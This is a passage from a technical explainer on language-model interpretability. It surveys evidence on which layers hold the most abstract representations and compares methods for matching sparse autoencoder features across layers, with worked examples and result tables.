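If the middle layers represent meaning best, their states should also be the most useful for other tasks. Skean and colleagues used the states at each layer as text embeddings for 32 tasks, such as classifying texts or grouping similar ones. They tested Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which uses no attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through.

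Because there are many intermediate layers and only one final layer, some intermediate layer will often outperform the final one by chance, though probably not by 16%. The results are therefore good evidence that the final layer is a poor choice, but weaker evidence that the best layer is in the middle.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, dispute the second point. They tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built for text embeddings on sets of three sentences, of which two mean the same and the third only shares their words. For example:

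- "The dog chased the cat."
- "The cat was chased by the dog."
- "The cat chased the dog."

A layer passes if the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. An embedding that recorded only which words occur would fail, because it would give the first and third sentences the same vector.

Performance often dipped or stopped improving at around 40 to 60% of the model's depth, and later layers best separated meaning from wording. Standard embedding tasks such as classification and retrieval showed a similar dip. A probe trained to recover the current token also did worst in roughly the middle half of the model. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the layers around halfway have suppressed the wording but not yet organised the meaning.

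Part of the dip could come from the very large state at the first position. If an average over tokens includes that state, every text gets nearly the same embedding in the layers where it dominates. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because states taken from the last token alone also tended to stagnate over the same range, and a similar dip appeared in a model whose entropy hardly changed with depth.

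The way tokens are combined can change which layer is best. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) looked for the best layer in 25 models on 13 datasets. When they averaged over tokens, the best layer was early in 61% of runs. When they used a special summary token, it was late in 67%. The best layer also depended on the task and how the model was trained, and they conclude that no fixed rule about depth carries over from one setting to another.

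Intrinsic dimension also did not help to find the best layer. In the encoder models, choosing a layer by its intrinsic dimension gave results 0.9 percentage points worse than always using the last layer. Most of the 25 models are BERT-like encoders and all have fewer than 600 million parameters, so these results are weak evidence about large chatbots. In a small extra test on Qwen3.5-4B, the best layer scored almost 4 points higher than the last on average.

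### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists also compare a language model's layers by how well each one predicts brain activity. People read sentences in a brain scanner, and the model processes the same sentences. For each layer, the researchers fit a linear regression that predicts the activity of each small region of the brain from the model's states at that layer. The layer's score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on sentences not used to fit the regression.

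Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, used 15 language models to predict brain activity. The predictions were better in regions that respond consistently to a concept, whether people see it in a sentence, in a cloud of related words or with a picture. This suggests that the models represent something beyond wording, but the study reports results only for each model's best layer.

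Cheng and Antonello report that intermediate layers predict brain activity best. The prediction scores also closely follow intrinsic dimension from layer to layer. In a 2025 comparison of fourteen models, Lei and colleagues also found the highest scores in intermediate layers. However, simple properties such as sentence length and word frequency can raise these scores, so a high score doesn't prove that a layer is abstract.

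Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, used a task in which the words carry little information. Each problem is a sequence of words arranged in a pattern such as ABCDDCBA, where each letter stands for a word. The researchers checked whether a model's states for two problems were more alike when the problems shared a pattern. In eight models with up to about 70 billion parameters, this similarity was almost absent in the early layers, peaked at 47.5% of the model's depth on average, and declined towards the output.

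This is some of the best evidence for the middle layers being the most abstract, because the pattern can stay the same while the words change. In Gemma-2-2B the peak was at layer 14 of 26, within the range where nonlocality levels off in the same model. But the peak's position varied between models, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. EEG recordings of people's brain activity matched the models' states fairly well (a correlation of 0.61), but the comparison used only each model's peak layer, so other layers might have matched better.

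### Why readable does not mean abstract

Many of these tests use linear probes, which predict a property from a weighted sum of a state's coordinates. High accuracy shows that some direction separates the test examples, but that direction may depend on particular words. For example, a probe for the sentiment of a film review could do well just by detecting "terrible" and "wonderful". Probes can even read the identity of the current token, which is about the least abstract property a state can have, and they do so most easily in the earliest layers.

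*A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) shows that a property can be easiest to read at one depth and most abstract at another. It trains probes to predict the difficulty of problems in one language, then tests them in others. Accuracy in the original language kept improving into the deeper layers, but transfer to other languages was best in shallower ones.

Suppose an early layer has one coordinate that tracks difficulty in every language, with a noise variance of 1. A later layer adds a second coordinate that works only for English, with a noise variance of 1/4. The best weighted average for English puts 80% of its weight on the second coordinate. The probe becomes more accurate on English, but most of its weight is now on a coordinate that is useless for German. To measure abstraction, we need to test a probe on wordings or languages that were not in its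 training data. The same goes for probes that predict whether an answer is correct.

A layer can also contain information that a linear probe can't read. Suppose two coordinates are each either 1 or −1, and the probe is meant to detect whether they match. No weighted sum of the two can separate matching from non-matching pairs, but an MLP in the next layer could easily compute whether they match. A rise in probe accuracy may therefore mean that the model has put information it already had into a form the probe can read.

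### Removing and swapping layers

One can also study a layer by damaging it and seeing what happens, rather than by reading its states. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. To delete a layer, they left its contribution out of the residual stream and ran the rest of the model as usual.

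When a layer was deleted or two neighbouring layers were swapped, the models typically kept 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Deleting the first layer severely damaged performance, as Belrose and colleagues had found in an earlier experiment. Swapping the last two layers did about as much damage in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. Among the layers in between, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one, so many middle layers don't depend heavily on the layer just before them.

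Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements, some of them also on Microsoft's Phi models, and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Approximate position | What the model does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Joins tokens into words and names | Damage is disastrous, and attention is mostly local |
| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Builds features from context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next token |
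| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Prediction neurons appear |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Removes or weakens some candidates | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that several stages can happen at once. Deleting layers also reveals little about abstraction. If ten layers each supply a tenth of the evidence that a text is sarcastic, removing one does little harm, as does removing a layer that contributes nothing. The claim that features become more abstract in the second stage rests on earlier probing and intervention studies that the paper cites.

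The largest model Lad and colleagues studied had 6.9 billion parameters. Later work on larger models supports the end of their sequence better than the middle. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues place their last boundary at 85% of depth, which is also where prediction neurons are most common in Lad and colleagues' models. But they place no boundary at the halfway point, and the early change they find comes at 20% of depth or earlier.

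### Where the peaks fall

Put on a common scale, the results look like this:

| Source | Measurement | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | High intrinsic dimension | About 20–60% in most models, 53–72% in OPT |
| Pinier and colleagues | States grouped by abstract pattern | Peak at 47.5% on average |
| Bandarkar and colleagues | Similar states across languages | Around the middle in ordinary models, jagged in hybrids |
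| Skean and colleagues | Best text embeddings | Often near 50% |
| Rizwan and colleagues | Separating meaning from wording | Weak at 40–60%, best later |
| Wendler and colleagues | Next word readable in English | 51–88% in Llama-2 70B |
| Lad and colleagues | Most prediction neurons | About 85% |

The layers that count as "the middle" therefore depend on the measurement. They can start a fifth of the way through a model or end close to the output.

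We should expect some of this spread because the measurements concern different things. Intrinsic dimension and the pattern task mostly concern what the model has read, and they peak earlier than the logit lens and prediction neurons, which concern what it is about to write. A model could finish most of its analysis of the input by the halfway point and spend much of the second half choosing the next word.

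But this can't explain why studies of text embeddings get different results, or why OPT differs so much from other models with the same number of layers. Architecture, tokenizer and training all seem to move the peak. Even in the pattern task, one standard deviation either side of the average covers roughly layers 11 to 19 of a 32-layer model, so two models compared at 50% depth may be at different stages of processing.

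## How can a feature in one layer be matched with a feature in another?

Measurements of whole layers can show that layer 14 is more abstract than layer 3, but not whether a particular abstract feature developed from a simpler one. To find that out, researchers have to match each feature with its counterpart in the next layer. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) found no close counterpart for more than half of the features at each layer of GPT-2 small. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) found that features in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B keep a similar meaning for about five layers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers used different standards for calling two features the same.

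### Same direction, same tokens or same effect

If a model carries a feature from layer 10 to layer 11 unchanged, the feature's entries in the two layers' dictionaries should have the same decoder direction, fire on the same tokens and have the same effect on later computation. In practice, two features can match on one of these criteria and differ on another.

A feature can fire on the same tokens in two layers even though its direction changes. Cho and colleagues compared the decoder directions of SAE features in GPT-2 small by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For 86.8% of the features in layer 0, no feature in layer 1 had a similarity as high as 0.3. Balcells and colleagues used the same SAEs and found layer 0 features that fire almost exactly when some layer 1 feature does. In one such pair, both features fire on "pad" and "pads",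 and their activations have a correlation of 0.99. These SAEs read the residual stream before each layer, so the input at layer 0 is only the embeddings. The model's first layer can apparently change the direction of the residual stream a lot while leaving the word easy to recognise.

Two features can also share a direction but fire on different tokens. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the early and late "Paris" features described earlier could both point along the vector for "Paris". Comparing directions would match them, even though the late one fires before the word appears.

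Features that fire on the same tokens can have different effects. Cho and colleagues found 627 cases in which two kinds of SAE for the same Gemma model both had a feature for the same token. Deleting the feature from one kind tended to disrupt later layers more than deleting the matching feature from the other kind, Gemma Scope. Because the model was the same, the difference came from the SAEs.

The right way to match features depends on the purpose of the match. To learn whether the inputs a feature fires on become more abstract, one has to know what it fires on in each layer. To steer a model, one needs a feature that has the intended effect. Directions are the easiest to compare, since this takes only the SAE weights. But *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that comparing directions doesn't test whether two features fire on the same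 tokens or whether one causes the other.

### Matching features that fire together

Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of text through GPT-2 small and computed the activations of all 24,576 features in each of its 12 layers. For every pair of features in neighbouring layers, they calculated four measures of how closely the two fire together.

The first is the Pearson correlation. Let $u_t$ be the activation of the upstream (earlier) feature on token $t$, $d_t$ the activation of the downstream (later) one, and $\bar u$ and $\bar d$ their averages. Then

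$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(d_t - \bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2 \, \sum_t (d_t - \bar d)^2}}.$$

The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion. It doesn't depend on the scale of either feature, which is useful because activations in different layers have different scales.

The other measures use only whether a feature is active, which here means that its activation is at least 20% of its maximum. If $U$ and $D$ are the sets of tokens on which the upstream and downstream features are active, then

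$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U \cup D|}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{|U \cap D|}{|D|}.$$

Sufficiency is the share of the upstream feature's firings on which the downstream feature also fires, and necessity is the share of the downstream feature's firings on which the upstream feature also fires. Suppose an upstream feature fires on the word "evidence" 100 times, and a downstream feature fires on evidence in court 40 times, 38 of them when the upstream feature also fires. The Jaccard similarity is 38/102, or 0.37, and the sufficiency is 0.38, but the necessity is 0.95. The downstream feature is therefore almost a special case of the upstream one, which the Jaccard similarity alone would not show.

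There are more than 6 billion pairs, so Balcells and colleagues needed a correlation cutoff for treating two features as the same. They started with pairs correlated at about 0.5, used the automatic descriptions to judge whether the two features had the same meaning, and raised or lowered the cutoff until it settled at about 0.95.

With this cutoff, more than half of the features had no counterpart in the next layer, or none in the previous one. This share rose to about 80% in the late layers. Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them.

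However, the cutoff is strict enough to exclude some clearly related pairs. For example, a layer 8 feature for long sequences of numbers and a layer 9 feature for phone numbers have a correlation of 0.82, which is below the cutoff. Unless they have closer matches, the first counts as disappearing and the second as appearing.

Some features do pass through many layers nearly unchanged. One chain runs through the first six dictionaries:

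| Layer | Automatic description | Correlation with its match in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Terms related to panic and anxiety | 0.97 |
| 1 | Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm | 0.99 |
| 2 | Instances of the word "panic" | 0.99 |
| 3 | Words related to feelings of fear or distress | 0.99 |
| 4 | Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis | 0.98 |
| 5 | Words related to the concept of panic | 0.96 |

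With correlations this high, neighbouring features in the chain must fire on nearly the same tokens. Their descriptions narrow to a single word in layer 2 and become abstract again afterwards, most likely because GPT-3.5, which wrote them, made errors. Matching can therefore show when an apparent change in abstraction comes only from the descriptions.

Small differences can still add up along a chain of matches. If each of two steps has a correlation of 0.95, the correlation between the first and last features could be as low as $2 \times 0.95^2 - 1 = 0.805$.

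### Features that combine, split or disappear

Necessity and sufficiency can also reveal features that seem to combine earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia has two upstream features with a necessity of at least 0.999. One fires on places in the Baltic region, and the other is described as "names of places, especially focusing on Estonia and individuals related to legal matters". Balcells and colleagues compare this to a logical AND because both upstream features are almost always active when the Estonia feature fires.

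High necessity means that the Estonia feature rarely fires unless both of the other features do, but those two could still often fire together without it. To confirm that the Estonia feature is an AND of the two, one would also have to check how often it fires when both of them do.

Other features seem to split. A layer 2 feature fires on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related layer 4 feature fires only on evidence in court. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, the researchers' summary for an online forum, describes later "evidence" features that fire in mutually exclusive contexts. Likewise, a layer 5 feature for "special" in several contexts leads to a layer 7 feature for "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official.

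Splits like this could account for some of the rise in nonlocality through the first half of a model. The feature for evidence in court depends on more context than the general feature does, but it still responds to the same word, in fewer of its uses.

A feature without a counterpart might also remain in the part of the next layer's state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. To check, Balcells and colleagues measured how much of the next layer's reconstruction error lay along the missing feature's direction. They found no sign of the missing features there and suggest that the features had split or merged. The test would not detect a feature whose direction had changed. The result also doesn't show that the model has lost the information, which could still be in the residual stream.

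None of these measures shows that the upstream feature causes the downstream one to fire. To test this, Balcells and colleagues took pairs from across the range of similarity, deleted the upstream feature and measured the change in the downstream one. The average change was larger for more similar pairs, but the relationship was weak, especially for Jaccard similarity. Deleting one feature at a time can also miss a real cause, because if two upstream features can each activate the downstream one, deleting only one of them has little effect.

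### Matching weights one to one

Balagansky and colleagues call their method SAE Match. It compares the SAEs' weights and needs no text. They applied it to the residual-stream SAEs of Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per layer. Every feature in one layer gets exactly one partner in the next, and the method looks for the pairing with the smallest total squared distance between partners. For decoder directions $a_i$ in the first layer and $b_j$ in the second, this means finding the pairing $\pi$ that minimises

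$$\sum_i \|a_i - b_{\pi(i)}\|^2.$$

The matching also uses the encoder weights, although the decoder weights alone work about as well. Matching the features is an *assignment problem*, like giving each of several workers one job at the lowest total cost, and standard algorithms can solve it.

The result can differ from choosing the best match for each feature separately, as *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) does. Take three features in layer 10 and three in layer 11 with these cosine similarities:

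| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

If we match each feature in layer 10 with its most similar feature, A, B and C are all matched with X. One-to-one assignment allows only one of them to be paired with X. Pairing A with X limits B to a similarity of 0.30, so the total is at most 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 1.35. Pairing B with X and A with Y gives 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.15 = 1.80, the highest total of all six pairings. When the directions have equal length, the pairing with the highest total similarity also has the smallest total squared distance, so the method would pair A with Y, B with X and C with Z.

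If A and B merged into X, one-to-one assignment can't represent the merger. It also can't represent the split of the "evidence" feature, because it can match that feature with only one of the later features. Choosing each feature's match separately allows mergers but leaves Y and Z unmatched, even though A is very similar to Y.

Both also match C with a feature in layer 11, although C resembles none of them. Requiring a minimum similarity would prevent this. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026), which follows features through training rather than across layers, accepts a match only if its score is at least 0.5. With that rule, C and Z would remain unmatched.

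Before matching features, Balagansky and colleagues adjust for scale. The activation thresholds of Gemma Scope features grow with depth, on average, along with the size of the residual stream. They *fold* each threshold into the weights by dividing the feature's encoder weights by it and multiplying its decoder direction by it. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2, an activation of 6 and a decoder direction of length 1. Folding changes the threshold to 1, the activation to 3 and the length of the decoder direction to 2. The feature contributes a vector of length 6 either way, so the SAE's output stays the same.

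Folding does change which matches are best. Every feature gets one partner, so the sum of the squared lengths is the same for all pairings. If $\theta_i$ and $\theta'_j$ are the thresholds in the two layers, minimising the total distance between the folded decoder directions is therefore the same as maximising

$$\sum_i \theta_i\,\theta'_{\pi(i)} \cos(a_i, b_{\pi(i)}).$$

Folding makes pairs of features with high thresholds count for more in the matching. It also produced more matched pairs with the same meaning, as judged by a language model that compared the features' descriptions.

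One can follow a feature over several layers by chaining the matches between adjacent layers. If feature 7 in layer 10 matches feature 300 in layer 11, which matches feature 42 in layer 12, then feature 7 is matched with feature 42. Chained matches worked for nearby layers, especially late in the model, but became less accurate than matches made directly between the two layers as the distance grew.

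### Why the early layers of Gemma match badly

Balagansky and colleagues found almost no matches with the same meaning before layer 10, and more after it. They attribute this mainly to differences in sparsity between the SAEs in the early layers. The layer 2 SAE uses 141 features per token on average, and the layer 3 SAE only 59. With one-to-one matching, at least 82 of the 141 features active on a typical token must have partners that are inactive on it.

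Differences in sparsity between layers can't fully explain the poor matches. Features still match poorly between layers 5 and 10, where the average number of active features only varies from 68 to 77. Matched features reconstructed the next layer better when the SAEs had more even sparsity, but the researchers kept the original SAEs for comparing meanings.

They also suggest that early features may respond to several unrelated things, which would make them hard to describe. Matched features in these layers sometimes fire together, so some of the matches could be right even though the descriptions differ.

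Feature directions also change most at the start of the model. Cho and colleagues found that in Gemma-2-2B, 82.8% of layer 0 features and 51.9% of layer 1 features matched no direction in the next layer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3. In later layers, fewer than 5% of features had no match.

Balagansky and colleagues also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the state at one layer, passed each activation to the matching feature in the next layer, decoded these activations with the next layer's SAE and continued running the model from there. If features keep their meaning, the decoded state should be close to the one the skipped layer would have produced. From layer 10 onwards, skipping a layer made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

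The test shows that, in the later layers, the matched decoder directions can replace the originals without much harm. It doesn't show that the matched features have the same meaning. In the later layers, matching did no better than a simpler control, which skipped the layer and decoded the state with the original SAE. In the early layers it did worse. Lad and colleagues had already found that models usually still work well with a single layer removed, so a good result may mean only that the layer changes little.

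### Why estimates of persistence differ

| | Balcells and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Balagansky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
| Criterion | Correlation of at least 0.95 | Cosine similarity of at least 0.3 | Smallest total distance between weights |
| Can a feature have no match? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Early layers | Under half persist | 13% persist from layer 0 to 1, then 84% to layer 2 | Almost no matches with the same meaning |
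| Late layers | About 20% persist | 60–70% persist | Similar meaning for about five layers |

The first two columns cover the same SAEs, so the gap between 20% and 60–70% in the late layers must come from the matching criteria. A cosine similarity of 0.3 is much easier to reach than a correlation of 0.95. A late feature could also keep roughly the same direction while new context changes when it fires.

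Balagansky and colleagues match every feature and report the average similarity of the descriptions, so they don't count features that disappear. Their model also has 26 layers, so each step covers about 4% of its depth, compared with 8% in GPT-2 small, which has 12. We should therefore expect fewer changes per layer in their model even if features last for the same share of each model's depth.

Differences between early and late features could also plausibly explain the opposite trends with depth. Early features in GPT-2 often detect a word. A word detector can fire on the same tokens in every layer even if its direction changes, so correlation would count it as persisting, while a comparison of weights might not. In late layers, directions are more stable, but features depend on more context, so their activations can change from one layer to the next.

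A better comparison would apply several methods to the same SAEs. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, do this with 100 pairs for each combination of layers. Their own method represents a feature by the contexts that activate it most. It takes the model's states for these contexts at one common layer and calculates how far one feature's set of states would have to move to become the other's. A language model then judged whether the matched features had similar descriptions:

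| Layers | Activating contexts | Best cosine match | SAE Match | SAE Match, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68% | 66% | 56% | – |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23% | 20% | 22% | 7% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17% | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 59% | 20% | 17% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 34% | 10% | 7% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 35% | 8% | 8% | 5% |

In GPT-2, the methods agree fairly well, and all of them find few similar features between distant layers. Chaining matches over six or more layers works badly, probably because one wrong match makes the later ones wrong too. If 56% of matches were right at each step and errors were independent, only about 3% of chains would be entirely right after six steps.

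The Gemma SAEs in this test were trained on MLP outputs rather than the residual stream. This probably explains the low scores for SAE Match and cosine similarity, since each MLP adds something new and need not reuse the previous one's directions. Features in neighbouring MLPs may still respond to similar text, which would explain the 59%. However, the judge's descriptions came from the tokens that activate each feature, which favours a method that matches features by their activating contexts.

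Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their matches and measured the model's prediction loss. In neighbouring layers, the loss was almost identical for all three methods, even in Gemma, where the judged similarity of their matches differed widely. This is another reason not to rely on replacement tests to show that two features have the same meaning.

### Two dictionaries for the same layer also disagree

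Even if a model changed nothing between two layers, SAEs trained on them would not have exactly the same features, because each SAE starts from random weights and different random seeds can lead to different features. To tell whether a missing match between layers is surprising, we need to know how often features lack a match between two SAEs trained on the same layer.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. They then matched the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features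 were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One had a good description, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", but its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and their similarity was only 0.10. Both SAEs were trained on the same layer, so a similar mismatch between neighbouring layers would not be enough to show that a feature had disappeared.

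Using the same seed for every SAE may also have helped SAE Match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope started from one seed, and they think the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on this. The shared seed could have steered neighbouring SAEs towards similar solutions, although it does not simply give matching features the same number, since pairing features by number worked badly. Retraining the SAEs with a different seed for each layer would show how much the shared seed helped.

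The best estimates of this noise in the residual stream come from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained many top-k SAEs per layer and called a feature unstable if it reappeared, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in at most 5% of the other SAEs. In GPT-2, with about 16,000 features per SAE, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma-2 2B, the share fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18.

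Seed noise therefore falls with depth in GPT-2, while Balcells and colleagues found that turnover rises. Their SAEs also use ReLU with a penalty on the sum of activations, which is a more stable design. At layer 7, 76 to 81% of the features in such SAEs reappeared almost every time. Seed noise alone is unlikely to explain why 80% of features lack a counterpart in the late layers. But two features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 don't necessarily have a correlation of 0.95. The right control is to train two SAEs on the same late layer and count how many features in one reach that correlation with a feature in the other. If only 40% did, a match rate of 20% between neighbouring layers would mean that roughly half of the features persist, assuming that the losses from seed noise and from the change of layer are independent.

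An unstable feature may also reflect a different way of dividing up the same information. Suppose one SAE has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has

- $\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1)$
- $\tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$
- $\tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$

Two sets of three features can span the same three-dimensional space even if no feature in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the other. With a matching cutoff of 0.7, all three features would seem to have disappeared. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where individual unstable features rarely reappear but the spaces they span do. When a group of related features disappears between layers, it is therefore worth comparing the spaces as well as the individual directions.

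Matching loses some kinds of feature more often than others. Among the unstable features, 39% of descriptions mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% among the stable ones, which more often concerned phrases. Stable features were also much more likely to have a match in the next layer. In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues found that the most persistent pairs were mostly features for names such as "Cruz" and "Scott". A set of features traced through many layers will therefore include too many for names and too few for word fragments to represent the model as a whole.

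## Where does a new feature come from, and does its match cause it?

Matching shows that features in two layers are alike, but not where the later one came from. A feature in layer 12 may resemble one in layer 11 because the residual stream carried it forward, or because the MLP in layer 12 wrote nearly the same direction again. Another feature may have no counterpart in layer 11 because layer 12 created it. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what attention and the MLP add between the two layers, then delete the supposed source and see whether the later feature still fires.

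### Comparing a feature with three possible sources

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues start with decoder directions alone. They take a residual-stream feature after some layer and look for the most similar feature in three other SAEs. One covers the residual stream before the layer ($R$), one the layer's MLP output ($M$) and one its attention output ($A$). If $d$ is the feature's decoder direction and $d_k^{(P)}$ are the decoder directions at place $P$, all scaled to length 1, the score for that place is the highest cosine similarity:

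$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}.$$

The best match at each place is a *predecessor* of the feature. The three scores suggest one of four origins:

| Similarity to the previous stream | Similarity to the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Carried over and processed by the layer |
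| Low | High | Newly created by the layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

A feature with $R = 0.9$, $M = 0.2$ and $A = 0.1$ was probably carried over, and one with $R = 0.2$, $M = 0.8$ and $A = 0.1$ is probably new. What counts as high or low differs from layer to layer. Laptev and colleagues repeat the comparison backwards, one layer at a time, to build a *flow graph* of a feature's possible history.

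The comparison works only if all the directions lie in the same space. Gemma Scope's attention SAEs take a 2,048-dimensional vector from inside the attention part, but the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. The researchers therefore trained their own attention SAEs, which affected the results.

### A particle-physics feature traced back from layer 24

One flow graph starts from a layer 24 feature of Gemma 2 2B for particle physics and leads back to the beginning of the model. These are some of the residual-stream features along the way:

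| Layer | Subject of the automatic description |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in families |
| 2 | Data from surveys and observations |
| 4 | Particle physics |
| 6 | Detection of dark matter |
| 7 | Measurements in particle physics |
| 11 | W and Z bosons |
| 16 | Particle physics experiments |
| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 24 | Particle physics and the Standard Model |

The MLP seems to have changed the feature at layers 7 and 17. At layer 7, the feature has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature for datasets and classification, but only 0.30 to its predecessor in layer 6. At layer 17, it has a similarity of 0.79 to an MLP feature for gauge theories and 0.48 to its predecessor in layer 16. Laptev and colleagues think the MLP added something about measurement to an existing physics feature at layer 7, and something about theory at layer 17.

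The scores at layer 7 fit a newly created feature better. If the feature begins there, the earlier entries are only the nearest directions the method could find, which would explain why the chain starts with family relationships. Some feature is always the most similar, so a flow graph can reach back to layer 0 even if the feature began later. In some steering experiments, the researchers cut a graph wherever the similarity to the previous stream fell below 0.5. By that rule, this graph would go back only to layer 17.

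### Three bands of layers

Laptev and colleagues tested whether the similarity scores reflect what happens when the model runs. They took 250 samples each of web text, short stories, mathematics and Python code, and chose five random tokens from each sample. For every feature active on a token, in every layer, they recorded which of its predecessors were also active. The scores mostly agreed with this activity. For example, features that fired with only their MLP predecessor tended to have a high MLP score and a low score for the previous stream.

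The mix of origins divides Gemma 2 2B into three bands:

- In layers 0 to 5, many features have no active predecessor, and the mix changes quickly.
- In layers 6 to 15, the mix is fairly stable.
- In layers 16 to 25, more features are carried over. Features that come only from the MLP have a small peak at layer 18 and then become rarer.

Llama-3.1-8B has a similar pattern, with bands at layers 0 to 8, 9 to 16 and 17 to 31. In both models, the last band begins a little after halfway, which suggests that later layers create fewer new directions. Balcells and colleagues found high turnover in late layers of GPT-2, but they compared when features fire rather than their directions, so the two findings are compatible.

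The first band is harder to interpret because a feature without an active predecessor could be new, or the matching could have failed. Cho and colleagues found that most layer 0 directions in the same model have no close match in layer 1, so matching failures are likely there. Across all layers, features without an active predecessor were the largest group.

The results for attention are also uncertain. Few features in Gemma had an active attention predecessor, but many in Llama did. The researchers suspect they did not train their own attention SAEs well enough. If so, the Gemma results understate the role of attention, which abstract features presumably need most.

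A feature's origin can also vary from token to token. A feature that on one token came only from attention had a 45% chance of also appearing in the group that came from both attention and the previous stream.

### Switching off the predecessor

To test whether a predecessor is also a cause, Laptev and colleagues deleted it on a single token, ran the rest of the layer and checked whether the later feature still fired. They deleted it by subtracting its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation, from the previous stream, the MLP output or the attention output. If $z_{\text{old}}$ and $z_{\text{new}}$ are the later feature's activations before and after, the effect is

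$$1 - \frac{z_{\text{new}}}{z_{\text{old}}}.$$

A fall from 8 to 2 gives 0.75, and a feature that switches off completely gives 1.

The experiment covered 13,106 cases, drawn from five tokens in each of 35 web texts, with up to 25 active features per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18. Deleting the most similar predecessor switched off the later feature much more often than deleting a random one of the five most similar, so the similarity ranking partly indicates which predecessors have a causal effect. For MLP and attention predecessors, however, deleting the best match worked about as well as deleting all five.

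Deleting a predecessor had less effect when others were active too. If a feature had active predecessors in both the previous stream and the MLP output, the researchers usually had to delete both to switch it off. In many cases, even after they had deleted every active predecessor, the feature was about as likely to stay active as to switch off. When it stayed active, something the matching had missed must have kept it on.

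The test left out features that had no active predecessor, so it can show how often a match is a cause, but not how many of the causes the matching finds.

Some of the successes also come from simple arithmetic, because encoder and decoder directions are similar in the Gemma 2 SAEs. Suppose a predecessor in the previous stream has an activation of 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the later feature. Subtracting it lowers the later feature's score by about 9, even if the layer does nothing. The predecessor is a real cause, because the stream carries the signal forward, but we learn little from the result about how the model computed that signal.

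### Steering at several layers at once

Flow graphs can also help with steering, because they suggest related features to change in other layers. To suppress scientific concepts, Laptev and colleagues started with ten features on subjects such as gravity and dark matter, from layers 3 to 24, and added related features from the flow graphs. They then had Gemma continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini scored the text for scientific content and coherence.

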